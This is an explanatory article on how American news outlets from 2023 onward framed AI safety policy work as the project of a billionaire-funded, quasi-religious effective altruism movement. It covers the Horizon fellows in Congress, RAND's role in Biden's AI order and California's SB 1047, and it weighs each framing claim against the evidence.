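# News coverage of AI safety policy as the agenda of a billionaire-backed doomsday sect: Washington fellows, California SB 1047 and after

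## Who funds AI safety policy work, and what it means to call it a sect

Since 2023, American reporters and commentators have often described AI safety policy work, meaning efforts to get governments to guard against severe harm from advanced AI, as the project of a rich and half-religious movement. They applied the description to students and to technology advisers in Washington, then in 2024 to the people behind a California bill, SB 1047, and later to the backers of other AI laws. Trump administration officials adopted it in September 2026. Parts of the description are true. One couple's fortune has paid for much of the work, and many of the people doing it belong to a movement called effective altruism or came to the subject through it.

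### The movement, the funder and the bill

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good per unit of money or time. The Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, with Beatrice Nolan, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The classic example of effective giving is buying malaria nets, which cost very little relative to the lives they can save. Over time, part of the movement came to prioritize existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and especially the risk from advanced AI. The reasoning, called longtermism, is that trillions of people may yet be born, so reducing a threat to all of them does more good than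 most ways of helping the billions now alive. Many effective altruists still buy nets, and many people worry about AI for reasons that don't depend on longtermism. "Doomer" is the mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.

Open Philanthropy was the grantmaker at the centre of this coverage. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its communications director gave three reasons in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025): the staff had in effect been outsourced staff for Good Ventures for most of the organisation's history but now worked with many donors; outsiders kept confusing it with better-known organisations;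 and "open" no longer fitted, because it no longer published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert. By then, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, for malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animals as well as AI. Other donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025, so "Moskovitz's money" describes the grants well up to about 2024 and slightly less well since.

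How much of the money went to AI is less clear. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than the present* (2022) put Open Philanthropy's spending on risks from advanced AI at $260 million since its founding. Nine months later, Nitasha Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, reported that nearly half a billion dollars had gone into a "pipeline of talent" alone. Tiku gave no breakdown, so the spending may have almost doubled or the two outlets may have counted different things.

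Funding for AI safety policy work goes mainly to fellowships, think tanks and advocacy groups. Fellowships pay people to learn the field or to work near policymakers. The best known is the Horizon fellowship, which places technology advisers in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Think tanks write research and proposals, and advocacy groups campaign for particular bills. Open Philanthropy also gave money to an AI company, OpenAI, reportedly $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

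In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of "covered models" write and follow safety plans against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. Covered models were AI models so large that the computing power to train them cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he called the bill well-intentioned and agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that it sorted models by cost and size without accounting for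 how risky their uses were. He then convened a working group, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which the committee's staff called much narrower in *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, now law, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk but prescribes no standard for doing so.

### Five claims in one headline

A frame is the choice of what to emphasize in a story, which suggests to readers how to judge its subject. A story can be framed without containing any false statements. Sect framing describes AI safety advocates in religious terms, such as "cult", "prophets", "converts" and "apocalypse". Strategy coverage is political reporting about who is winning, who pays and why, rather than what a policy would do. A reporter can do either without the other, and accurate strategy coverage can still leave readers with no idea what is in the bill.

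The two combine easily. Take an invented headline:

> Billionaire's AI doom cult staffs Senate to enrich friends' firm

Readers of this coverage get a single impression, roughly that the people it describes are doing something wrong. That impression combines five separate claims, which need different evidence.

"Billionaire" is a claim about who pays, and grant records and tax filings settle it. Checking them used to be fairly easy because Open Philanthropy kept its grants in one central database. Since the renaming, each fund shows a set of featured grants instead, which probably makes the total harder for an outsider to add up. Who pays has a modest but real bearing on how to judge a policy. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who is himself a longtermist by some definitions, told MIT Technology Review that a few funders with a particular ideology select, knowingly or not, for the ideas that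 resonate with them. If Kemp is right, ten think tanks with the same funder do not offer ten independent opinions, and a legislator who hears all ten praise a bill should count them as fewer. The funding does not change the merits of the bill's clauses.

"Staffs Senate" describes where the paid people work. Employment records and disclosure forms can show that someone worked in a Senate office, but showing that the person changed anything requires more evidence, such as a draft, a memo, or a changed paragraph and someone who remembers who changed it. If the claim is all true, the complaint is about process, including whether the senator knew who paid the salary and whether the ethics rules covered it. Disclosure or a different payroll would fix that. An outside stipend for the drafter does not make a sound amendment unsound, though it is a reason to reread it.

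The word "doom" is a claim about what these people believe, which one can settle by asking them or reading what they wrote. Membership in a movement is a poor guide to belief. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among the early staff and funders of the AI company Anthropic, yet neither Dario Amodei nor Daniela Amodei, who run it, has identified as an effective altruist. Belief does bear on the merits of a policy, since a real danger of extinction would be an excellent reason to legislate. But a list of who believes in the danger is weak evidence of whether it is real.

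Someone who finds the idea of an AI takeover absurd could still support SB 1047 to prevent the weapons and cyberattacks it lists. Still, reporters did not invent the extinction theme. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis of the bill with an open letter from AI company employees that mentioned human extinction, and they recommended the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of that prospect.

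The phrase "to enrich friends' firm" contains two claims, that a firm would profit and that profit was the purpose. To assess the first, one can look at which firms fall under a rule, what compliance costs firms of different sizes, and who holds shares. Establishing the second requires documents or testimony. What companies lobby for is some evidence, although companies misjudge their interests and sometimes posture. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This counts against any theory that the big incumbents wanted the bill, but less against a theory about Anthropic in particular. Anthropic did have personal ties to Open Philanthropy, because its co-founders included the wife and brother-in-law of Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-chief executive when Tiku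 wrote.

Of the five claims, this one comes closest to addressing the merits of the policy. Regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, is a real defect in a law. But finding it requires reading the law and working out its effects on competitors. The drafters' character and family ties don't change whether a rule shuts out small firms.

The "cult" label is the hardest to settle because resemblances are so easy to find. An essay from the Social Science Research Council sets out the stages of an apocalyptic story: a prophecy that urges people to prepare, a time of trials, a point at which survival is at stake, and a rescue. One of its examples is an approaching asteroid. An astronomer who had really found such an asteroid would also fit the pattern, so fitting it doesn't show whether a warning is true.

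A group's conduct is better evidence of whether it is a sect than its story about the end of the world. The relevant conduct includes whether members who dissent lose friends or grants, and whether the group seeks out critics or avoids them. The scattered evidence from 2022 and 2023 is mixed. Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI alignment club, wrote in his plan that the club would avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", and Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who co-taught a class on human extinction, described to Tiku an "alternate universe" of online forums that cut academics out. But the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for critiques of the movement, and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. If the group did punish doubt, its members' agreement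 with one another would be weaker evidence for their views, just as sharing a funder makes it weaker, but arguments that outsiders can check for themselves would be unaffected.

### The vocabulary by mid-2023

Most of these words appeared in print well before SB 1047. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review described MacAskill's change from sceptic to "true believer". The same article mentioned Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon that spring, backed by $11 million from a political action committee that Bankman-Fried had set up. One constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds", and he lost the primary. *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023), a Bloomberg Businessweek article published in March 2023, had "zealotry" in its subheading.

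The fullest early version came from Marc Andreessen, an opponent of regulation and co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he published the long essay on 6 June 2023 because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrowed a distinction from economists who study reform movements. In the campaign for Prohibition, Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while bootleggers stood to grow rich once it was illegal. He described the Baptists of AI as people who truly believe in existential risk, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He argued that bootleggers tend to win, citing the bank reforms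 after 2008. Congress set out to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but he said those same banks had since grown much larger.

So far this is a testable claim about profit. Andreessen then stretched it, writing that anyone who draws a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too, and that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". This is a different charge, because a bootlegger in his original sense gains from the regulation itself, which removes competitors, while a researcher at a think tank gains from having a job, which the law in question may do nothing to protect. If being paid were enough to make someone a bootlegger, the label would cover nearly every expert on either side, including venture capitalists. Andreessen, who sat on the board of Meta, repeated the argument on a podcast. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'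 that want to regulate A.I.* (Confino, 2023) reports that his firm's spokesperson declined to give examples when asked which big companies he meant.

The cult passage comes later in the essay, after Andreessen has argued the substance. He concedes that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and argues that AI is mathematics and code with no goals of its own and that the doomers offer no testable hypothesis. He then turns to their motives, which he says he would not normally do. In the copy on the site of his firm, a16z, he calls AI risk a cult that has drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors, including Bankman-Fried. To support this, he inserts AI terms in square brackets into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism. The comparison is strained where the definition turns to rewards. Millenarian believers expect a reward in the purified world to come, but the best he can supply for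 the doomers is that people will at least admit they were right, which any forecaster hopes for. VentureBeat's *The future of AI is unknown* found a "mystical Promised Land" in Andreessen's own optimism.

Tiku's report followed on 5 July. Its subtitle, quoted that day in Lizka (2023), *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, described a "billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students "to fight killer AI". The report itself is more measured and much more specific than Andreessen's essay. Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $1.5 million to start a Stanford programme on existential risk. Its new university fellowship paid student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, with up to $100,000 more for their groups' expenses, and AI safety groups had appeared on some 20 campuses in about eighteen months. Tiku was careful to attribute the comparison with religion to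 critics, who say the movement's claims can sound "closer to a religion than research". Mukobi, told that some people find the movement cultish, said he understood the concern.

One heading in the article reads "The 'EA Kool-Aid'", a reference to the drink in the Jonestown mass deaths. The phrase comes from Steve Luby, the professor of medicine who taught the extinction class with Edwards. Contrary to what the heading suggests, Luby was saying that nobody needs to drink the Kool-Aid to have genuine concerns about AI.

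The critics Tiku cited had different politics. Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, objected that talk of extinction had "hijacked" a conversation about harms already happening, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending, and wanted remedies for those. Andreessen feared that such talk would slow the technology down. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, responded to Gebru's criticism by saying that present and future harms both come from systems that don't behave as their programmers intended, and that his organisation had put money where others were putting little. Under Lizka's post, an Open Philanthropy employee thanked Tiku for letting them respond to several points before publication.

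By July 2023, claims about money, belief, profit and religion were all circulating, but the claim about access to government still had little support. Andreessen had complained of worried policymakers in Washington without saying who worked for them, and the students in Tiku's report were mostly heading for AI companies and nonprofits. That autumn, Politico's reporters looked into who was working in congressional offices.

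## 2023 to early 2024: Politico's reports on funded AI advisers in Washington

On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon, who covers tech lobbying. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He wrote further reports through February 2024, and other outlets relied on them for much of their coverage of the movement's access to government.

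### The fellows and where they worked

The pay came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began as an Open Philanthropy programme. Open Philanthropy's own records confirm the figures and show that it recommended $2,869,940 for the first class of 15 fellows in 2022. That is about $190,000 per fellow, though part of the money went on running the programme and on grants to host organisations. Two fellows went to Congress, three to federal agencies, and ten to think tanks and nonprofits such as the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. By late 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates got $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot.

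By then Horizon had fellows in better-placed offices. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a retelling in a right-wing magazine, reprints Bordelon's list. A Horizon fellow worked for each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three chief partners on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Another, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Four of a hundred Senate offices is weak support for the phrase "took over Washington", but these were roughly the four with the most influence on AI law.

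The headline's phrase "AI advisers" was also imprecise. Bordelon wrote that the fellows with Schumer's partners worked on "AI or biosecurity", so some of them may have had little to do with AI. When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, his one example was a fellow who had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

It is harder to say what the fellows in Congress did. Bordelon wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", in a passage reprinted in the finance blog Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). He cited photographs showing at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among fellows' activities. The same words appear in Open Philanthropy's call for applicants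 to the 2022 class, which had a September 2021 deadline. There they describe work a congressional fellow could expect to do, along with preparing for hearings and building coalitions, and the call was written months before that class started. Some fellows probably did help draft AI bills, since drafting is ordinary work for Senate staff, but this evidence doesn't show which bills or clauses would have been different without them.

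### RAND and the licensing proposal

Open Philanthropy spent a small part of its Washington budget on Horizon. In April 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that has long advised the government, $5.5 million to study "potential risks from advanced AI", and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and Bordelon called him a luminary of the effective altruist community. In September 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing Anthropic's directors, and stayed until the end of the year. Zwetsloot, who helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy was the center's main funder. Bordelon put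 the grantmaker's spending on researchers at RAND, CSET and other think tanks at "tens of millions of dollars".

Bordelon's best evidence of an attempt to shape the law was an email from Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND whom he described as a well-known effective altruist. On 19 April 2023 Alstott wrote to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing rules that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, stressed that it was "not a RAND report", and asked the recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet.

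A dated email with a draft policy attached is much stronger evidence than a job description, but it is evidence about Alstott, who was at RAND rather than Horizon. RAND's AI grant arrived in the same month, but that doesn't mean the grant paid for the proposal. Naked Capitalism reasonably asked how somebody with a senior job at RAND had found the time for so much freelance work.

Readers of the passage learn much more about how the proposal circulated than about what was in it. "Constrain the proliferation" might mean requiring a licence to train a very large model. It might also mean limiting open models, which anyone can download and run. Such limits would have affected many more people, including academics and start-ups that train nothing large themselves. Someone could reasonably favour one of these policies and oppose the other.

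### Whether the programme chose fellows for their beliefs

A donor can influence policy advice by choosing the advisers, even without telling them what to say, so it matters how Horizon's fellows were selected. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that Horizon had "originally started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil" until it could set up its own legal entity. He said Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Zwetsloot gave the Chronicle much the same account. He said Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project because he had no experience running a nonprofit and no legal structure for one, but that he "ran the project independently".

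Open Philanthropy, however, wrote the 2021 call for applicants in its own name throughout. Outside advisers would help "us" to evaluate applications, and extending a placement required agreement from Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host. The two accounts are compatible if "us" meant Zwetsloot and his colleagues working under the funder's name, though an applicant in 2021 could not have known that.

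The call was for people whose interests, work or expertise bore on the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and similar fields. The application included a personal statement, a short essay and up to 200 words on motivation. The published criteria select by subject and do not mention extinction or effective altruism, but the choice of subject also filters applicants by belief to some extent. A computer scientist who thinks talk of long-term impacts draws attention away from biased lending software has less reason to apply, and would find the statement of motivation harder to write.

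Zwetsloot also said that after selection, Horizon took no policy positions and imparted none, and that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda. Its fundraising policy was to refuse money from any donor who appeared to want specific policy outcomes. That would exclude a donor who wants a particular clause in a bill, but not one who wants more people in Washington to take a certain subject seriously. Open Philanthropy had described a similar aim in its call, writing that managing the long-term impacts of these technologies was one of its top priorities and that it wanted to help people "interested in our priority areas" try policy work. This is not improper, and most foundations could write the same, but it means Horizon can be sincere about its independence while its funder gets what it hoped for.

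Zwetsloot also said Open Philanthropy was always meant to become one funder among several. The Chronicle listed two others, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 grantmakers, based on tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 per cent, in a single 2023 grant. Another $14 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors the filings don't have to name, so the couple's share could be higher.

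### Conflicts of interest and who would gain from licensing

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement regardless of how Horizon chose its fellows. He thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation or brief lawmakers on matters from which their backers might gain. Levine and Zwetsloot denied that the funder steered the fellows, but Stretton's objection would apply even if the funder never contacted them. Bordelon reported that the arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

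Stretton then made a stronger claim, that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This is true only if Open Philanthropy counts as the industry, and the ties that Bordelon documented vary in how well they support that. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but as a grant, which gives the donor no share of later profits. OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, but that gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. People with these connections are likely to be friendly, but a financial motive is more plausible for Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor.

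The Chronicle raised a related concern with Zwetsloot, that some fellows came straight from big AI companies. He replied that former employees are sometimes quite critical of those companies because of what they have seen there. Zwetsloot had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months. Neither side offered evidence about what Blumenthal's fellow actually advised.

Licensing was the likeliest way for anyone to profit. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could satisfy a licensing regime, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Altman had urged Congress to adopt one. Levine replied by email that rules for the most advanced models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies that already had vast resources, and that start-ups and independent researchers would gain by comparison,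 because they were building less dangerous systems and need not be subject to the rules. Bordelon then wrote that "many AI experts dispute Levine's claim" and cited Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who said that any limits on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies the advantage.

Levine and Raji were partly talking about different firms. If only the largest models need a licence, a start-up that builds a small one pays nothing, as Levine said. But a start-up trying to overtake OpenAI would need the licence too, and the paperwork would cost it proportionally more, which is Raji's point. Which effect is larger depends on where the threshold lies and what compliance costs. Bordelon explained licensing only briefly, as a government requirement for licences "for companies to work on advanced AI", and moved on to the connections between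 the people who might benefit. The passage could leave readers with a firm opinion of Moskovitz, but it didn't explain enough about licensing for them to decide between Levine and Raji.

### The charge of distraction

More broadly, Raji wanted policymakers to deal with privacy, misinformation and copyright, and called Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophe "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Venkatasubramanian saw a push to make long-term risk the only thing anyone cared about, because AI was "going to take over the world, Terminator, blah blah blah". He asked what these claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone could be. Those are the right questions, but Bordelon doesn't answer them by writing that "many AI thinkers" regard the threats as "science-fiction concerns". Plenty of others disagreed, and the previous May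 many researchers and executives, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, had signed a public letter naming extinction as a risk from AI.

The charge holds only if the fellows promoted concern about long-term risk at work and present harms lost attention as a result. On the first point, Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotech research in Russia. He picked the examples, so they are weak evidence about the average fellow, but auditing AI tools for equity is close to what Raji was asking for. The second point depends on what Congress would have done without the fellows. It had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before Horizon existed, which suggests that privacy legislation faced bigger obstacles than a dozen or so fellows. Later experiments directly tested the separate question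 of whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms.

Venkatasubramanian also said that researchers, companies and organisations that shared Open Philanthropy's approach were telling lawmakers "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". This accuses them of spreading fear to gain power, a charge that goes beyond distraction and would need evidence of what they privately believed.

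### How other outlets retold the October report

Four days later, Fortune's AI newsletter ran *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, in which Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is wrong for the fellowship, because Open Philanthropy had published the names and backgrounds of all 15 members of the first class as they were starting work, and its grant page lists their hosts. Horizon also announced its 2023 class on social media that August. Alstott's email would have supported the word better, but Lazzaro didn't mention it.

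Lazzaro also left out Horizon's name and every reply from the people accused. Bordelon had written that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles", but Lazzaro wrote that they were "directly influencing AI policy" and, by the end, that "Silicon Valley forces" were trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". The newsletter did note that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 24 times what Open Philanthropy recommended for Horizon's first class.

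The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, changed a different part of the story. Bordelon had written that the fellows were "closely tied to a powerful influence network" that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks. The Daily Caller version said the fellows themselves were working in these offices "to shift policy focus to the existential risk of the technology", which turned a statement about their connections into one about their purpose. The article also called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" and said that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. Two of the four senators it named as hosts were Republicans. It asked the organisations for comment and kept Levine's denials, which Fortune had left out.

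The New American opened with "deep-pocketed companies" spending to win policies that suited their bottom line and closed with an "authoritarian playbook" in which fear becomes the excuse for more government control. The rest of its account was fairly complete and included Raji, Stretton and Levine. It also reported a grant of "$5.2 billion" to the Center for AI Safety, evidently meaning $5.2 million, since $5.2 billion is more than Open Philanthropy had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away in total by late 2025.

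Naked Capitalism, a left-leaning blog, made the strongest accusation about motive. It wrote that Open Philanthropy's money was "being laundered" through Horizon for an agenda "clearly" designed to protect the profits of Silicon Valley incumbents and investors. Laundering means hiding where money came from, but both organisations had openly disclosed the source. The blog based its claim about the agenda on a theory from an unnamed "surveillance state insider", who held that anyone with enough computing power can easily copy AI, so its investors needed a scare to keep small competitors out. It moved the denials to a footnote and called them "pious defenses". It also called Levine's argument about licensing "patent nonsense" because a large firm can bear the costs more easily, but didn't tell readers that Levine expected small developers to be exempt. One commenter disputed the profit motive,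 reasoning that the funders already had money and power and so were more likely "true believers" in a "cult like movement".

These outlets agreed about the payments and the offices but saw different conspiracies in them. The Daily Caller described the money as Democratic, while Naked Capitalism said it served monopolists. The left-wing magazine Jacobin argued in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that CSET had in effect directed Biden's October 2022 ban on selling advanced chips to China, and that the real danger of the movement was its hawkishness. Jacobin's evidence was that senior White House officials had come from CSET, where they had written in favour of such controls. At most one or two of these accounts can be mainly right about what Open Philanthropy wanted, and the grant records don't show which.

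Semafor's own reporting that autumn found much the same pattern of funding as Politico's. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, published on 20 October, Matsakis (2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the capital in recent months, that most of them were linked to effective altruism, and that some wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

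### December 2023: company-funded fellows, Biden's order and "religious converts"

On 3 December Politico ran Bordelon's *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft*. By Stretton's rule this was a clearer conflict of interest than Horizon's, because Google and Microsoft sell AI and would have to obey whatever Congress passed. The headline is ordinary strategy coverage, with payers, recipients and a policy debate. It contains no religious language, perhaps because Google has no doctrine about the end of the world to describe. But if the worry is that outsiders pay Senate staff, the outsiders' beliefs don't matter, and the companies' fellows should trouble a reader at least as much as Horizon's.

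The practice was also older than either programme. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy named fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and by TechCongress as its models. It noted that 100 offices had been interested in the association's 30 congressional fellows in 2019. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists an AI fellow who joined Todd Young's office in January 2024 and another who went to the House Science Committee. Young's office and the committee had also taken Horizon fellows. Congressional offices were short of people who understood the technology and took them from several sources.

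Bordelon's report of 16 December, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key roles in Biden's AI order*, had the most consequential finding of the series, that RAND had helped to draft the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which retells the report, the order brought in comprehensive reporting requirements for AI. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research critical topics and then share the results, which reads more like a defence of the practice than a denial. Unlike the reporting on the Horizon fellows, this report links a specific rule to an organisation that worked on it, in a year when that organisation received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy. It is good evidence that funded experts had influence. DailyAI's summary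 that effective altruism had "heavily influenced" the order doesn't help a reader judge the separate question of whether companies ought to report on their most powerful models.

Congress, meanwhile, showed some independence. On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that was setting up an AI safety institute. The six, named in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), included the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat. According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they complained that AI safety research was self-referential, lacked rigorous critique and had no agreed scope or definitions. They wanted to know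 how the agency would award its money.

This criticism is about the work itself, and a researcher could answer it by producing better work. It doesn't mention religion or depend on a theory of anyone's motives. Bordelon covered the letter under the headline *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, which emphasizes RAND's connections. The letter also fits a little awkwardly with the picture of a captured Congress, since it came from the House Science Committee, one of the places where Bordelon had found Horizon fellows.

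The religious vocabulary first appeared on 30 December in *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, which contains the phrases "religious converts" and "almost messianic". VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes more of the article. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called the funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration". Bordelon himself wrote that a "small army of adherents" has descended on the capital and "is dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approach the technology".

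"Dominating" is a factual claim. RAND's work on the order gave Bordelon some support for it at the White House, but it was an exaggeration for Congress, since the article came two weeks after the Science Committee's letter and no federal licensing law had passed. "Infiltration" implies that the newcomers hid who they were, which was untrue of fellows whose names, hosts and funder were on public web pages. "Converts" is harder to judge, because it means only that people changed their minds but suggests that they did so without good reasons. A reporter could check that by asking what had persuaded them.

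### The frame spreads to a story about computer security

VentureBeat picked up the idea from Politico. In December 2023 its reporter wrote about how AI companies protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. A second article, *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, said the first had left out "some important context", the connections between effective altruism and the people in the story. In the January 2024 follow-up, the reporter wrote that Bordelon's work had prompted this coverage.

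The people interviewed in January gave little reason to think that effective altruism had much effect on whether AI companies protected their models' weights. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, who had ties to the movement, had said that protecting the weights was his top priority, because anyone who got the whole file would have the entire neural network. Nick Frosst of Cohere, a competitor, thought that language models posed no existential threat and harshly criticized effective altruism, but Cohere still protected its weights for business reasons. So did AI21 Labs, whose co-founder Yoav Shoham doubted that weights were the key to misuse.

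Several of the others disputed or refined Politico's reporting. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had been working on AI risk long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that it was wrong to think the officials were being duped. By then Beall ran a firm that sold AI testing to government, though it took no philanthropic money. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND itself, thought effective altruism and effective accelerationism, an opposing movement for building AI faster, were both the assumptions of a small group and not "particularly helpful". He could say this to a reporter while working at RAND, which is some evidence that RAND had no uniform view.

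Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave perhaps the best version of the distraction charge. Once someone treats the end of the world as a realistic possibility, he said, "logically every other kind of risk pales into insignificance". He was objecting to a way of reasoning, so his objection would hold even if nobody had funded its advocates. An effective altruist could reply that a catastrophe should count for less in proportion to how unlikely it is. The two would then be arguing about how likely the catastrophe is, as Venkatasubramanian had asked them to. Bremmer also thought it wrong to assume that "purely cynical business calculations" lay behind the push to secure model weights.

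### February 2024: the lobbying "doomsayers"

In February 2024 Bordelon moved from covering fellowships to covering open lobbying. Two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in a single quarter. Lobbyists in Washington must file public reports, so anyone can check such figures, and later filings show similar amounts. Legis1, a service that tracks the filings, counts $483,720 for the Center for AI Policy from December 2023 to the spring of 2025, or about $80,000 a quarter, all of it spent on the group's own staff.

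The report called these groups "AI doomsayers". In Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a critic of the industry objected that "AI safety advocates" would have been the fair term, and saw the choice as a sign that the press favours technology companies. The label is also somewhat inaccurate, because a doomsayer announces that disaster is coming, and a group that pays lobbyists to get a law passed presumably thinks the law would help.

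Not all the money came from the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna. The Center for AI Policy's fundraising appeal *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025* described the group's main funders as "mid-level and major donors" worried about AI, and mentioned a recent grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker separate from Open Philanthropy. That fund does have rich backers, so "billionaire-backed" isn't an absurd description here.

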